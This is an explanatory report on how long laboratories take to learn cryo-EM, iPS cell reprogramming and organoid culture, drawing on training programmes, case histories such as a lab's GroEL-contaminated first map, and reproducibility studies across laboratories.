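The Stanford-SLAC CryoEM Center (S2C2), a US national center in California, trains people in the entire cryo-EM workflow. According to its *Training Program Overview*, this typically takes a month or more, in one stretch or several, and staff can offer guidance for up to a year. Trainees who don't yet have a protein of their own learn on a standard one such as apoferritin, which laboratories also use to test their microscopes. They still have to learn later how their own protein behaves on a grid. Trainees who are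 stuck on a particular protein get training built around it, with emphasis on preparing and judging frozen samples.

These periods are hard to compare because each institution sets its own definition of a trained user. At Duke, "superuser" covers all 14 trained members of one group. At Montana State University, each of three experienced groups has one designated super user, who can do basic alignment and has permission to load grids, as Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues (2026) explain in *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility*.

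### Badges as a shared definition of independent operation

The US national centers offer proficiency badges, which are the closest thing cryo-EM has to a common definition of independent operation. *Merit badges*, a page from the National Center for CryoEM Access and Training (NCCAT) in New York, lists the requirements. Trainees study the theory, pass a knowledge test, watch a staff demonstration, and practise with and without supervision. They then take a practical test in which two staff members observe them at separate times.

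The other national centers accept the badge, but they first give the user an orientation and verify their proficiency. Zimanyi (2026) describes the approach to new users as "trust but verify" in *An introduction to national cryoEM center resources*.

NCCAT divides cryo-EM skills into separate badges and notes that a researcher may need several for a project. Sample preparation alone has nine, including separate ones for four models of plunge freezer and for freezing by hand. NCCAT plans three levels for microscopes, and only the highest covers troubleshooting without help and working outside staffed hours. But it still lists the microscope and data-processing badges as "coming soon", so the shared definition is much more settled for sample preparation than for the rest of the workflow.

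The badges also expire, after about a year for room-temperature work and data processing, about six months for freezing, and about three months for general microscope operation. The centers evidently think that people lose these skills quickly. If a laboratory collects data only twice a year, its trained user might have to prove their competence again each time.

A badge records what someone can do, but not how long they took to learn it. The centers must have a good idea, since they schedule the practice sessions and run the tests, but none seems to have published how many sessions trainees need or how many trainees fail. With those figures, cryo-EM would have something close to the learning curves that exist for surgery.

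### The Glass laboratory's first structure

The fullest account of a laboratory adopting cryo-EM comes from Karen Glass's group at the University of Vermont. The group studies ATAD2B, a human protein that helps regulate how cells package and use their DNA. The researchers had long used X-ray crystallography, which determines a protein's structure from how its crystals scatter X-rays, and had applied it to one small part of ATAD2B.

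The nearly full-length protein was harder to study. It was considerably larger than anything the group had purified before, and four litres of bacterial culture yielded only about 1.25 milligrams, with a lot of other protein mixed in. That was too little and too impure to grow crystals. Cryo-EM needs less protein, and the group understood that it tolerated impurities somewhat better. Other researchers had also already used it to solve the structure of a related protein from yeast.

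A postdoc from the group attended a short course at NCCAT, where the staff thought ATAD2B was a good candidate. Vermont had no plunge freezer or suitable cryo-microscope, so the group joined NCCAT's training programme. Four members travelled to New York in pairs for week-long visits each month over a year, and each pair taught the rest of the laboratory when they got back. If the pairs took turns, each person spent about six weeks at the centre, similar to the training periods at Duke and Stanford.

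Early images showed rings made of seven copies of a protein, which was odd because ATAD2B's known relatives form rings of six. The group thought the seven-part rings might point to a new function, but it did check the protein's identity. It sent the purified sample and bands cut from a gel to a mass spectrometry service, which identifies proteins from the masses of their fragments. The service found human ATAD2B in every sample.

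Reassured, the group went ahead, and NCCAT collected three large data sets totalling 33,366 images. At the Van Andel Institute's rate, that is about three and a half days of microscope time. The best data set gave a 2.81 Å map on the laboratory's first attempt at a cryo-EM structure.

The researchers could not fit ATAD2B into the map. They tried the predicted structure of the whole protein, then its separate parts, then clusters of two, three and four copies. Eventually they showed their images to an outside expert for advice on the fitting, and the expert immediately recognised the protein in them as GroEL.

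GroEL is a bacterial protein that helps other proteins fold. Bacteria make more of it under stress, and producing a very large human protein is stressful for them. GroEL forms two stacked rings of seven copies each, with about the same total mass as six copies of ATAD2B, so the column that sorts proteins by size had not separated the two. The mass spectrometry service had first searched only databases of human proteins, so it correctly identified ATAD2B but could not detect GroEL. When it added databases of *E. coli* proteins, it found GroEL in about the same quantity as ATAD2B.

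The group had unknowingly tuned its purification, freezing and data collection to suit GroEL. To try to rescue the data, it trained a particle-picking program called Topaz on the GroEL particles, which were clearer. Topaz unexpectedly found far more ATAD2B as well, 127,733 candidates compared with about 20,000 before. After the group discarded the junk, fewer than 100,000 remained, enough for a map at about 4 Å. The group wanted to see how ATAD2B holds ATP, the molecule that fuels it, but the map was too coarse.

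Next, the group tried a published method for washing GroEL out of a sample. After several rounds of adjustment, the gel still showed as much GroEL as before, and another session at the microscope confirmed this. The group then stopped producing ATAD2B in bacteria. A neighbouring laboratory at Vermont taught the group to produce the protein in insect cells, and within four months it had pure ATAD2B.

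*Cryo-EM Structure of Human ATAD2B Reveals a Hexameric Organization* (Malone, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the structure the Glass laboratory set out to determine, a ring of six subunits resolved at 3.0 Å using protein from insect cells. The laboratory's co-authors included Michael Cianfrocco, a cryo-EM specialist at the University of Michigan, and staff from NCCAT.

### Dating the learning period

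Zafar and colleagues give few dates, but the laboratory's applications to NCCAT supply some. Glass's *Biographical Sketch* in an undated application, apparently from spring 2021, mentions cryo-EM only as something the laboratory plans to use. Glass's *Biographical Sketch* of December 2024 dates the NCCAT training to 2022–2023. By the end of 2022, the laboratory had images from a top-end microscope, which it included in the preliminary results for a further proposal, Glass's *Molecular mechanisms of chromatin recognition and remodeling by the ATAD2/B proteins* (2022). The caption calls the particles ATAD2B, but the laboratory was still producing the protein in bacteria, so some of them were very probably GroEL.

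In December 2024, Glass wrote that Cianfrocco was giving the group more training in data processing, and did not list a structure of the full protein among the group's results. The 3.0 Å structure appears in Malone's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Functional And Structural Characterization Of Atad2 And Atad2b Conserved Domains*. The laboratory therefore took roughly two to four years to get the structure it wanted after starting its training, and about another year to release the paper.

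In this case, learning to use the equipment took much less time than getting a structure of the group's own protein. Each member spent several weeks on the training, spread over a year. The GroEL map shows that by then they could freeze a sample well and process the images to high resolution, although NCCAT's staff had collected the data. The map was the group's first success, but it was of the wrong protein, and they went on to use the GroEL images as practice data, much as Stanford's trainees use apoferritin. Getting a map of ATAD2B took much longer because it depended on biochemistry, and because for a long time nobody realised that the biochemistry had gone wrong.

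It is unclear how much of the delay was due to GroEL. The insect cells account for four months, and the failed fitting, rescue and washing must have added more, but Zafar and colleagues don't give dates for them. The group was also running other projects, so these were not years of full-time work.

### Is this case typical?

The Glass laboratory is hard to compare with many others. Public databases hold tens of thousands of cryo-EM maps, but they record when a laboratory deposited a map, not when it took up the technique, and they contain nothing from laboratories that tried and failed. Nobody seems to have used them to work out how long first-time laboratories take, and the few other documented cases are only partly comparable.

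Montana State University chose the equipment for its new facility in 2019, rebuilt the rooms in 2020 and installed the microscope in early 2021. The first test, on apoferritin supplied by the manufacturer, produced a map at 3.32 Å from just 83 images. The facility then deliberately picked an easy protein for its first project, a hollow shell made of twelve identical copies. This symmetry helps because every particle contributes twelve views of the same unit. The map reached 1.86 Å. In another early project, on the bacterial ribosome, the particle's very large size helped. The team attempted a smaller protein without symmetry only after these projects, and solved it at 2.6 Å.

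The papers on the shell protein and the smaller protein both came out in 2025, about four years after the microscope arrived. This seems similar to the Glass laboratory's timetable, but the comparison is limited because Gauvin and colleagues don't say when they obtained the maps, both papers include other experiments that would have taken time, and three groups on the campus already had substantial experience of cryo-EM. Montana's example is better evidence about strategy than about timing. Starting with a protein that is likely to work lets a laboratory test its technique separately from its biochemistry, whereas the Glass laboratory had to learn both at once on a difficult protein.

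At the fast end, Meng and colleagues describe a project at the Van Andel Institute that took six months from launch to publication. The project solved the structure of TRPC3, a channel that lets charged particles through the cell membrane. They credit the speed to quick access to the institute's own microscopes. They presumably chose this example because it was unusually fast, and they don't say how experienced the team was, so six months is better treated as a best case than as the time a newcomer needs to learn the technique.

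Other crystallographers have made the same move. Zimanyi reproduces a March 2024 webinar notice in which Wolfgang Peti, a specialist in crystallography and nuclear magnetic resonance, described cryo-EM as "a routine tool in our laboratory". He did not say when the laboratory began using it.

The Glass laboratory may have been unlucky to make its particular mistake, but contamination is a common problem. Zafar and colleagues describe GroEL as a very common contaminant of proteins made in *E. coli*, and they list several others that turn up in cryo-EM samples. The group should have been faster than average, since it already knew how to purify proteins and solve structures, could send four people for training and had free help from a national center. It therefore seems believable that other laboratories would need more than a year for a first difficult protein. However, a single well-documented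 case is not enough evidence to treat two to four years as the norm.

### Getting results without learning every step

A laboratory doesn't need to master every step to get a structure, because shared facilities can do much of the work. Harvard's facility lets users start collecting data while they are still learning. New users first learn to freeze their own protein, beginning with settings that worked for staff or for other users with similar samples. They can then take the grids to a screening session in which a staff member runs the microscope.

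The user has to attend this session but needs no experience. The staff member shows them how to judge the ice and the particles and suggests what to change next time. If a grid looks good, staff can use the last slot of the day to set up overnight data collection, and automatic processing gives a first indication of the protein's shape. A user can get this far without having operated the microscope.

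Users who want to learn more can book short sessions to practise finding a spot on the grid, setting the height, centring on a hole, focusing and taking a picture, until they can judge a sample themselves. Once a sample is good enough to justify it, they train in full data collection until they can work independently.

By mid-2022, a little over three years after opening, the facility had around 200 users and 50 publications. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because one paper may involve several users and Walsh and colleagues don't report how many people left without a structure. They acknowledge that training users and keeping research moving can conflict. A project goes faster when staff do the difficult parts, but the laboratory then stays dependent on them.

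The Van Andel Institute tries to make every user self-sufficient because it has too few staff to run everyone's sessions. Montana State pairs inexperienced users with one of its three expert groups. NCCAT will collect data from grids that are ready, and some regional facilities accept purified protein and freeze it themselves.

Laboratories that rely on outside help often have to wait for it. Zimanyi explains that NCCAT takes applications four times a year and returns the reviewers' scores four to six weeks after each deadline. A laboratory that has just missed a deadline therefore waits about four months before it can schedule a session, and its grids must arrive at least two weeks before that session. Montana's users wait between a few days and two weeks. At Duke, the group can screen grids in the morning and start collecting data from the best one that afternoon, so a beginner there may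 see the results of more freezing attempts in a month than one who has to travel to a national center.

Outside help is also less complete for the protein itself. Harvard's staff advise on purification, and the facility requires images showing a protein's internal structure before it grants time for data collection. This keeps poor samples off the microscope, but the GroEL images would probably have met the requirement easily. NCCAT's staff had worked with the Glass laboratory from the beginning, and the error still reached the final map. Zafar and colleagues don't say whether anyone at the center had looked closely at the seven-part rings. An expert who did look identified them in a moment, so a laboratory new to cryo-EM could save months by showing an expert its first averaged images before booking the expensive microscope.

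## How long does it take to learn stem-cell reprogramming?

Nobody seems to have measured how long people take to learn reprogramming. Available accounts suggest that someone who already grows other kinds of cells needs several weeks of training to look after iPS cells, and that making a new line takes about two months even when it works. Kits have made the cells much easier to produce than in 2007, but have helped less with keeping them in good condition for months or turning them into neurons, heart muscle or other cells an experiment needs.

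### From skin cells to an iPS line

A skin cell carries genes that were active in the early embryo but no longer uses them. To reprogram it, researchers add working copies of a few of these genes, called factors, which switch others back on. Schwartz (2008), in *Training the next generation of pluripotent stem cell researchers*, lists the two sets of four factors that first worked in human cells. Both sets include OCT4 and SOX2.

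Beers, Linask and colleagues (2015), at the US National Institutes of Health, give a day-by-day protocol in *A cost-effective and efficient reprogramming platform for large-scale production*. The operator puts skin cells in a dish and adds a Sendai virus, which carries the reprogramming factors into them. Two days later, the cells have often changed shape, so the operator can see whether the delivery worked and repeat it if it didn't. On day four, the operator moves the cells to a plate coated with a protein gel, and after that mostly feeds them and waits. By about day 25, some cells have formed colonies that look like embryonic stem cells.

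The operator then has to find the right colonies among many more cells that haven't converted, which according to Schwartz takes "a trained eye". Beers and colleagues usually pick no more than 12 colonies, grow each separately and end up with three to six lines. Whenever the cells fill a dish, the operator divides them among new dishes, a step called passaging. Many colonies that look right at first die or turn into other cell types within a few passages.

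Finally, the laboratory tests the surviving cells. Beers and colleagues stain them for two proteins typical of pluripotent cells (those that can become almost any cell type) and measure the activity of more genes. Their collaborators then check that the cells can still form different tissues.

### What the kits changed

The table compares the early methods with the one Beers and colleagues use. The time and yield figures for the early methods are those usually quoted. The information on feeder cells comes from *Tips and tricks for successfully culturing and adapting human induced pluripotent stem cells*.

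| | Early human methods | Beers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the factors | Several viruses, which insert the genes into the cell's chromosomes | One treatment with a virus from a kit, which leaves the chromosomes alone |
| Supporting the cells | A layer of living mouse or human "feeder" cells | A protein gel and a medium of known composition |
| Time until colonies are ready | Three to four weeks | About 25 days |
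| Cells that convert | Roughly 0.01% to 0.1% | Up to 3% |
| Separating the colonies | Picking by hand | Picking by hand, or diluting the cells so that one colony grows in each well |

The yield has risen 30- to 300-fold, but the wait is about as long as before. The 3% yield is a best case because it comes from limited tests on two standard cell lines, and Beers and colleagues report that yields from different patients' cells can easily differ a hundredfold. They also seem to have counted colonies with a stain that marks many colonies that later fail.

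Even so, a higher yield makes failures much easier for a beginner to interpret. At the bottom of the early range, a dish of 10,000 cells would produce one colony on average, so more than a third of dishes would have none even if the operator did everything right. At 3%, the same dish would produce about 300 colonies, and an empty dish would almost certainly mean that something had gone wrong.

The newer methods also remove some tasks. Learners who used feeder cells had to keep a second culture healthy to support the first. Chengzu Long, who studies heart disease at New York University, says in an interview (Koppal, *Trends in Cell Culture*) that with feeder-free systems you only have to plate the cells on a coating. Beers and colleagues loosen cells from the dish with a salt solution that favours iPS cells over other cells, so the cultures are usually pure without further selection.

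A new laboratory can skip some of the learning by buying commercial medium. Paul Burridge, a stem-cell researcher at Northwestern University interviewed in the same article, says that commercial iPS medium costs about ten times as much as the medium his laboratory makes, but his laboratory needed "a number of years" to formulate and test its own recipe. Long advises new laboratories to buy medium at first and make their own only when they need large amounts.

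Beers and colleagues say their method lets one technician make 20 to 40 cell lines at a time, compared with two to four samples per person for many researchers. They also say even a small laboratory could use it. They don't describe the technician's experience or report a trial with newcomers, so we don't know how much the method shortens the learning period.

### Learning periods for three different skills

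People who say they "work with iPS cells" may mean making them, keeping them growing, or turning them into another cell type. Someone can be good at one of these without having done the others, because laboratories can get finished lines from cell banks or colleagues.

The only documented training period for making iPS cells is a ten-day course at the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California. The hospital had taught stem-cell culture since 2004, and in 2008 it won a federal grant to add reprogramming. Reprogramming takes many weeks, so the instructors planned to give students cultures at every stage on the first day, from untreated skin cells to colonies ready for freezing, and have them advance each culture by one stage. Schwartz, who was to teach the new material, expected students to leave with the essential skills for making iPS cells in their own laboratories.

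That was a prediction about a course that hadn't yet run. The plan gives students practice at every step, but they never have to work with the results of their own early mistakes, because if they damage a culture on day three, someone else has it by week four. Students would make their first complete attempt after the course.

Beers and colleagues estimate that reprogramming and the first expansion of the colonies take about two months with the usual methods. Someone running one round after another could therefore complete about six a year, or 12 to 24 samples at two to four per round. Someone learning patch clamping can make that many attempts in a few days. Practice is also expensive, since materials for a project with six samples could cost more than $10,000. Harvard Magazine's *Stem-cell science evolves* (2010) reported that deriving a line took "as long as a year", which suggests that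 early attempts took even longer, although the article doesn't specify how much of that year was spent on failed attempts.

*The Care of the Cell* (Suzuki, 2015) gives the best account of how people learn to keep the cells healthy. It draws on fieldwork that Suzuki began in 2012 at a leading Japanese eye-research laboratory. The laboratory's new technicians had all grown other cells before, but they still had to train under its experts, whom colleagues called "iPS sommeliers". The experts rarely had time to run molecular tests during routine culture, so they judged the cells by eye. Recruits looked down the microscope with them and noted the words the experts used, such as *puri-puri* (plump) for healthy cells.

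Within several weeks, the recruits were responding to changes in their cells. Suzuki doesn't say whether they could work alone by then, and some were still having serious trouble. One recruit, Takuro, had good cells on Saturday but found them deteriorating on Monday and had no idea what had happened. The experts usually couldn't explain such changes either.

Suzuki also took two weeks of lessons as a complete beginner. The instructor thought iPS cells were too difficult for a beginner and started with mouse connective-tissue cells. On the second day, photographs showed that Suzuki's cells were too crowded in some places and too sparse in others. The several weeks that the recruits needed are therefore not a usable estimate for someone with no experience of cell culture.

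No source gives a learning period for turning iPS cells into a particular cell type, and no stem-cell facility seems to have published an entry requirement like the Van Andel Institute's 40 hours at the microscope. A single attempt at making neurons of the cerebral cortex can take 80 days or more, so a learner can complete about four a year if they are done one after another. Suzuki's laboratory needed about ten months to get from a patient's skin cells to a sheet of retinal tissue for transplant. Learners can start several batches in parallel, but if they have misunderstood something, they may repeat the mistake in every batch before the first is finished.

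### How fast the method spread

We could also infer the learning period from how quickly other laboratories adopted the method. Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto published the original mouse result in August 2006. Ten months later, in June 2007, Rudolf Jaenisch's group in Massachusetts reported its own reprogrammed mouse cells. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* credits both papers, among others, with the rapid growth of the field. In November 2007, the Kyoto group and a group in Wisconsin each reported human iPS cells, using different sets of factors. Burridge and his colleagues made theirs in 2008.

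These laboratories were about as well prepared as anyone could be. Jaenisch's laboratory had long experience with mouse embryonic stem cells, and James Thomson, who led the Wisconsin group, had been the first to isolate human ones. Burridge had worked with human embryonic stem cells since 2003. Ten months is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast experts could reproduce the method and publish, but not to how fast a laboratory that had never grown a stem cell could do so.

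The method also spread quickly. Scott, McCormick and colleagues counted 15 papers using human iPS cells in 2008 and 161 in 2010 (*Democracy Derived?*, 2011). To see whether the method was bringing new laboratories into the field, they looked at the 2008 and 2009 papers' senior authors. Of the 69 who had used human iPS cells, 55 had also published with embryonic stem cells in those two years, and only 14 had used iPS cells alone. Nearly half of the 69 belonged to one network of past and present collaborators, centred on Harvard and Wisconsin.

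Scott and colleagues concluded that experience with embryonic stem cells carried over to reprogramming, and that the technique was "not so easy that a flood of new investigators" was entering the field. They are probably right, but the 55 may include some newcomers. Because iPS cells were so new, researchers were expected to compare them with embryonic stem cells, and one scientist told the team that papers without the comparison didn't seem to exist. A laboratory that had just taken up both kinds of cell would therefore be counted as experienced.

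None of this shows how long a typical laboratory took to learn the method. Scott and colleagues also surveyed researchers at a 2010 conference. Of those who used only iPS cells, about half made their own lines and the rest requested them from other laboratories, so a paper based on iPS cells doesn't show that its authors could make them. Publication dates also include the time needed to do the experiments, write them up and get them through review. Like the dates in the cryo-EM databases, they don't show when a laboratory started, and they exclude laboratories that gave up.

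US restrictions on federal money for embryonic stem cells also affected the pace, because iPS cells offered a way around them. According to Stanford Medicine's *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research* (2011), Scott's team thought this was the main reason researchers adopted iPS cells faster than they had adopted embryonic ones. Earlier experience with embryonic cells also helped. The difference in speed is therefore weak evidence of which of the two is easier to learn.

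### Craft or science?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work someone can learn from instructions. The sociologist Mianna Meskus, who studied laboratories that make iPS cells, regards the work as a craft. In a talk summarized in the University of Cambridge's *Science as Affective, Embodied and Material Relations*, Meskus argues that biomedical knowledge rests on "embodied skill" and emotional engagement with the cells. Meri Firpo, a stem-cell biologist at the University of Minnesota, says "There's no point where these cells become routine" (Chi, in *Pluripotency for the Masses*). Burridge disagrees with Meskus, saying "this is a science, not an art."

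The accounts disagree partly because they describe different skills and different periods. Firpo is talking about keeping cells from turning into other types over months of replating. When Burridge says that iPS cells are easy, he means easier to generate than embryonic stem cells, with which he already had five years' experience. He also describes the culture work as hard, time-consuming and inflexible. Meskus visited some laboratories in the technique's early years, when they were still struggling to make fully tested lines with normal chromosomes. Burridge was speaking after stem-cell work had, in his words, gone from "a boutique science to a standard technique".

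Expert guidance from Japan suggests that a good enough protocol can replace some of an experienced researcher's judgement. Aoi, Asaka and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Publication*, say that better materials have made stem-cell culture feasible for many laboratories, but that it is still technically demanding even for people who are good at growing other cells. They turn some of the expert's judgement into rules. If many differentiated cells appear soon after passaging, for example, or growth suddenly speeds up, the laboratory should normally discard the culture and thaw an early frozen stock. After about ten passages, it should recheck the cells' appearance, growth, gene activity and chromosomes.

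Other parts are harder to write down in advance. Aoi and colleagues say that lines differ in how fast they grow and how readily they change into other cell types, so each laboratory has to set its own standards for each line. No single marker proves that a cell is still pluripotent. So even an experienced person has something to learn from an unfamiliar line, which is close to what Firpo means.

### Five laboratories with the same cells and instructions

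StemBANCC, a European project to build a large collection of iPS lines, tested whether experienced laboratories get the same results when they follow the same written instructions. Meskus's chapter *Between Craft and Standardized Production* treats the project as an example of the push to standardise stem-cell work, but the test showed how much local habits still matter.

In *Reproducibility of Molecular Phenotypes after Long-Term Differentiation to Human iPSC-Derived Neurons* (2018), Volpato, Smith and colleagues gave five laboratories the same two iPS lines, one from a healthy person and one from a patient with inherited Alzheimer's disease. Three laboratories were academic and two industrial, and the organisers considered the group a "best case scenario" because of its experience. Each laboratory followed a shared protocol to turn both lines into cortical neurons three times, and took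 samples after about 50 and 80 days. The project then measured gene activity in all the samples centrally.

All five laboratories made the right kind of neurons, and each could tell its two cell lines apart by their gene activity. But only 15 genes were on all five laboratories' lists of genes that differed between the lines, partly because three of the laboratories had detected few differences. The lists from the two most consistent laboratories overlapped by about half.

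When Volpato and colleagues combined the data, the samples grouped by laboratory instead of by cell line. To find out why, they used a statistical method to divide the variation unrelated to the biological comparison into factors. Differences between laboratories accounted for 60% of the variance in the first factor and 38% to 40% in each of the next three.

The original 60% is the laboratory's largest share of any one factor of unwanted variation, but later papers quote it more loosely. *Addressing variability in iPSC-derived models of human disease*, by members of the same group, gives it as the laboratory's maximum share of the "captured variation". *Application of human induced pluripotent stem cells for tissue modeling and therapy*, a 2026 review, gives it as a share of the variation across the results, which makes it sound as though laboratories could account for most of the differences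 in the data.

Several habits went along with the differences between laboratories:

- how many times they had passaged the cells before starting
- how much medium they changed
- whether they fed the cells at weekends
- whether they used frozen precursor cells

Published protocols often leave these details out. Weekend feeding is especially interesting because of Takuro's bad Monday, though nobody established what had gone wrong with his cells. With only five laboratories to compare, some of these correlations could easily be due to chance. If they are real, they support Burridge's view, because a protocol can specify all four habits.

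The mix of cells in the dish also varied. In the two laboratories where the team examined individual cells, support cells called glia made up 15% of the culture in one and 21% in the other. *Cross-site reproducibility of human cortical organoids reveals consistent cell type composition* later found a more consistent mix across sites that grew organoids from a single line with a single protocol, so large differences between laboratories aren't inevitable.

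The most worrying result for a learner comes from the laboratory that Volpato and colleagues call C. Although its repeats agreed closely, which most people would take as a sign of mastery, only 1,480 of the 7,524 genes it found to differ between the two lines remained after the team corrected for unwanted variation. The correction required data from the other laboratories. A new laboratory can run the same check on a smaller scale by growing a line that an established laboratory has already characterised and comparing the results.

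How much this matters depends on what the laboratory wants to measure. The Alzheimer's line carried a mutation that directly changes the proportions of certain protein fragments, and the laboratories reliably detected that change despite their other differences. A new laboratory looking for a strong, direct effect like this could get a trustworthy result much sooner than one looking for small shifts in thousands of genes.

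## How long does it take to learn organoid culture?

Someone who already grows cells can learn the basic handling of intestinal organoids in one or two sessions of a few hours each. A learner can often tell within a week or two whether organoids from adult tissue are growing. Brain organoids take about three months to mature, so a learner gets far fewer chances to correct mistakes. Nobody seems to have published an attempt-by-attempt learning curve for either kind. The nearest substitute is the share of patient samples that a laboratory turns into organoids, but that share can rise for reasons other than skill.

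### Two ways to grow an organoid

The quicker route starts from adult tissue or a tumour, which already contains cells that can keep renewing themselves. The researcher breaks up the tissue, mixes the cells into a cold gel and puts droplets of the mixture on a warm plate, where the gel sets. With the right medium, the cells multiply and organise themselves into tiny structures. The researcher then passages these structures by breaking them up and giving the pieces fresh gel and more room.

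According to *Establishment and Culture of Human Intestinal Organoids Derived from Adult Stem Cells*, starting a line from a biopsy takes about three hours, and growing enough of it to freeze or experiment on takes another two to four weeks and two passages. The first organoids can appear sooner. *The potential and limitations of intrahepatic cholangiocyte organoids* reports that bile-duct organoids form within three to seven days. Tumour organoids can take much longer. *Patient-Derived Organoids Predict Treatment Response in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Smabers, Wensink and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch trial that tested organoids from 42 bowel cancers. These took a median of 61 days to grow enough for freezing, and the slowest took 166 days.

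The other route starts from pluripotent stem cells, usually iPS cells, which the grower first has to keep healthy. The cells then have to form the tissue from scratch. *Cross-site reproducibility of human cortical organoids reveals consistent cell type composition* gives a typical timetable for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The grower puts 9,000 iPS cells in each well of a plate, where they clump together, and adds chemicals that steer them towards brain tissue. On day 7, the grower embeds the clumps in gel, and a week later removes them from the gel and moves them to a small spinning bioreactor. The grower then has to feed them every two or three days until day 84.

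By day 14, a good organoid has visible buds that resemble the early wall of the cortex, but more than 70% of its cells are still immature. By day 84, more than half are neurons. A laboratory that wants to study neurons therefore has to wait about 84 days to fully assess a batch. *A Hybrid 2D/3D Approach for Neural Differentiation Into Telencephalic Organoids* describes a similar method, with cell types checked at day 69.

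Both routes usually depend on a gel such as Matrigel, which comes from mouse tumours and varies between batches. In the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *5 questions on organoids with Hongorzul Davaapil and Amy Yeung* (2025), Davaapil, who trains the institute's staff in the technique, warns that the same organoids can turn out quite differently in two batches of gel. When a project needs consistency, the institute orders all its gel from a single lot. A beginner who changes batches partway through a project may wrongly attribute the difference in results to their own technique.

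### What training courses cover

The University of Calgary's Human Organoid Innovation Hub trains people to isolate intestinal stem cells and passage the organoids in two sessions of three to four hours, a week apart, according to its *User Fee Guide for Snyder Members* (2025). The learner sees whether the first session worked, but staff look after the organoids between sessions. The hub encourages people with experience of ordinary cell culture to continue in their own laboratories.

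The University of Colorado's courses are similarly short. The Organoid and Tissue Modeling Shared Resource's *Consultation services* page lists a two-hour introduction to organoids and a four-hour comprehensive course, but its course on growing iPS cells takes multiple days. Anyone growing organoids from pluripotent stem cells needs the iPS skills as well. Neither facility reports how many trainees could maintain a line on their own afterwards. HDDC, a digestive-disease research centre at Harvard, also helps investigators run a pilot experiment to set up the technique in their own laboratories, which should be a better test of whether the training worked.

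Longer courses differ in how much experience they expect. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Generation and application of organoid disease models* (2023) asks for experience with cell culture but not with organoids. According to Stanford University's *Stanford Brain Organogenesis Workshop* page, the week-long course in May 2026 requires experience with both stem cells and neural organoids because that year's course concentrated on advanced experiments.

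Emory University's *Test kitchen for brain organoids attracts chefs* (2024) describes a five-day workshop for ten scientists, some of whom planned to set up the method in their own laboratories. On the timetable above, cells seeded on the first morning would not be ready to embed in gel until after the workshop ended. The participants presumably practised on organoids that the instructors had started earlier, as in Schwartz's course on reprogramming. They would not know whether a batch of their own had worked until months after going home.

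Madeline Lancaster, who developed brain organoids around 2012, calls making them "so simple" in *It's so simple to make brain organoids* (The Biologist, 2022). A laboratory needs a small shaker inside an incubator and can buy a kit with a protocol. Lancaster thinks the hard part is knowing what to do with the organoids and how to analyse them. Bennett Novitch, a stem-cell researcher at UCLA, has compared the field to "the Wild West" because laboratories use different methods and their organoids don't always look alike.

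Pluripotent cells readily become brain tissue unless something pushes them towards another type, so a first success may well be easy, but getting the same tissue every time is harder. A newcomer also has to recognise a success. Lancaster's first organoids formed by accident when some cells didn't stick to a plate, and a stem-cell biologist later told her that he had seen the same thing and thrown the cells out.

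### Success rates over time

The best record of a laboratory improving comes from the Dutch trial. Smabers and colleagues established organoid lines from 107 of 205 biopsies (52%) from patients whose bowel cancer had spread. Their success rate rose from 22% in 2018–2020 to 75% in 2023.

Practice was only one of the things that changed during what looks like a learning period of several years. The team also replaced several ingredients of the medium, got biopsies into culture faster and changed which patients it included. It was hardly new to organoid culture, since it had staff from HUB Organoids, a company that specialises in the technique.

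Smabers and colleagues describe some of what they learned, including to allow more time before first splitting a culture and to respond to what they saw in the dish instead of following the protocol strictly. *Comprehensive dissection of rectal cancer organoids in responses to chemoradiation* reports that another group also came to delay the first split, to between 9 and 12 days. A newcomer can now read this advice and avoid some of the failed cultures that probably led to it.

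The rectal cancer group had already established 96 lines from 112 biopsies (86%) when it revised most of its procedure, adding antibiotics to the washing solution and finishing all processing within 90 minutes. Its total then reached 142 lines from 163 biopsies. If that total includes the earlier samples, the group succeeded with 46 of the 51 later ones (90%). An improvement this small could easily be due to chance.

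A laboratory's success rate also depends on the tissue it receives, so two equally skilled laboratories could have very different rates. *Patient‐Derived Organoids from Colorectal Cancer with Paired Liver Metastasis Reveal Tumor Heterogeneity* reports organoids from 58 of 72 samples (81%) between September 2018 and June 2020, when the Dutch rate was about 22%. Those 72 samples came from surgery, whereas the Dutch team used needle biopsies, which contain much less material.

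Most groups publish a single success rate for a whole project, so readers can't tell whether results improved with practice. *From Patient Liver Tissue to Organoids* reports 45 lines from 55 attempts over 20 months. *Towards personalized induction therapy for esophageal adenocarcinoma* reports 16 successes from 28 samples over a year. Bacteria spoiled six of the other samples, and six failed to grow. *The generation of glioma organoids and the comparison of two culture methods* mentions that the success rate with brain tumours had improved since the start, but gives only the overall results, 10 of 22 with one method and 26 of 43 with the other.

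Definitions of success also vary. *Patient-Derived Bladder Cancer Organoid Models in Tumor Biology and Drug Testing*, a review, found success rates from 33% to 100%. Some groups counted organoids as a success if they survived for more than a week, while others required at least six passages. Some lines stopped growing after three to five passages, which cut one success rate from 100% to 70%. Someone who has kept organoids alive for a week has had a first success but may still lack a usable line.

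The success rate also depends on which samples are counted. In *Establishment of lung cancer organoid lines from malignant pleural effusion*, a group first got 5 lines from 60 samples of fluid from around patients' lungs, which is 8% of all samples received or 14% of the 36 that looked good enough to culture. After adding a supplement to the medium, the group got 30 lines from 119 samples (25%). The rate tripled, about as large a rise as in the Dutch trial, but the group had already handled 60 samples by then, so practice may explain part of the increase.

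Many groups don't publish enough data to calculate a success rate. *Establishment of Breast Cancer Organoids* found complete figures in only 10 of 59 studies, with an overall success rate of 71%. Laboratories with poor rates have less reason to publish them, so a newcomer who grows organoids from only half of their samples may be closer to normal than the literature suggests.

The Dutch team knows the date of each biopsy, so it could probably plot the laboratory's overall success rate attempt by attempt, but it would have to adjust for differences between the samples. The team's statistical model estimated that individual biopsies had between an 8% and an 87% chance of success, depending on the date, the patient's sex, a blood marker and the type of hospital.

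### Three laboratories with one protocol

*Cross-site reproducibility of human cortical organoids reveals consistent cell type composition* compared organoids from three research groups, in Philadelphia, Washington and North Carolina. All three belonged to a working group on iPS cells and used the same iPS line, the same bioreactor parts and, apart from one early run, the same lot of gel.

Each site attempted the protocol at least once for practice before any of its results counted, and the groups rehearsed setting up the bioreactor and the first month of growth. They also agreed on what to record and that a batch needed at least 92 organoids at day 14 to continue. Each site then completed at least four batches.

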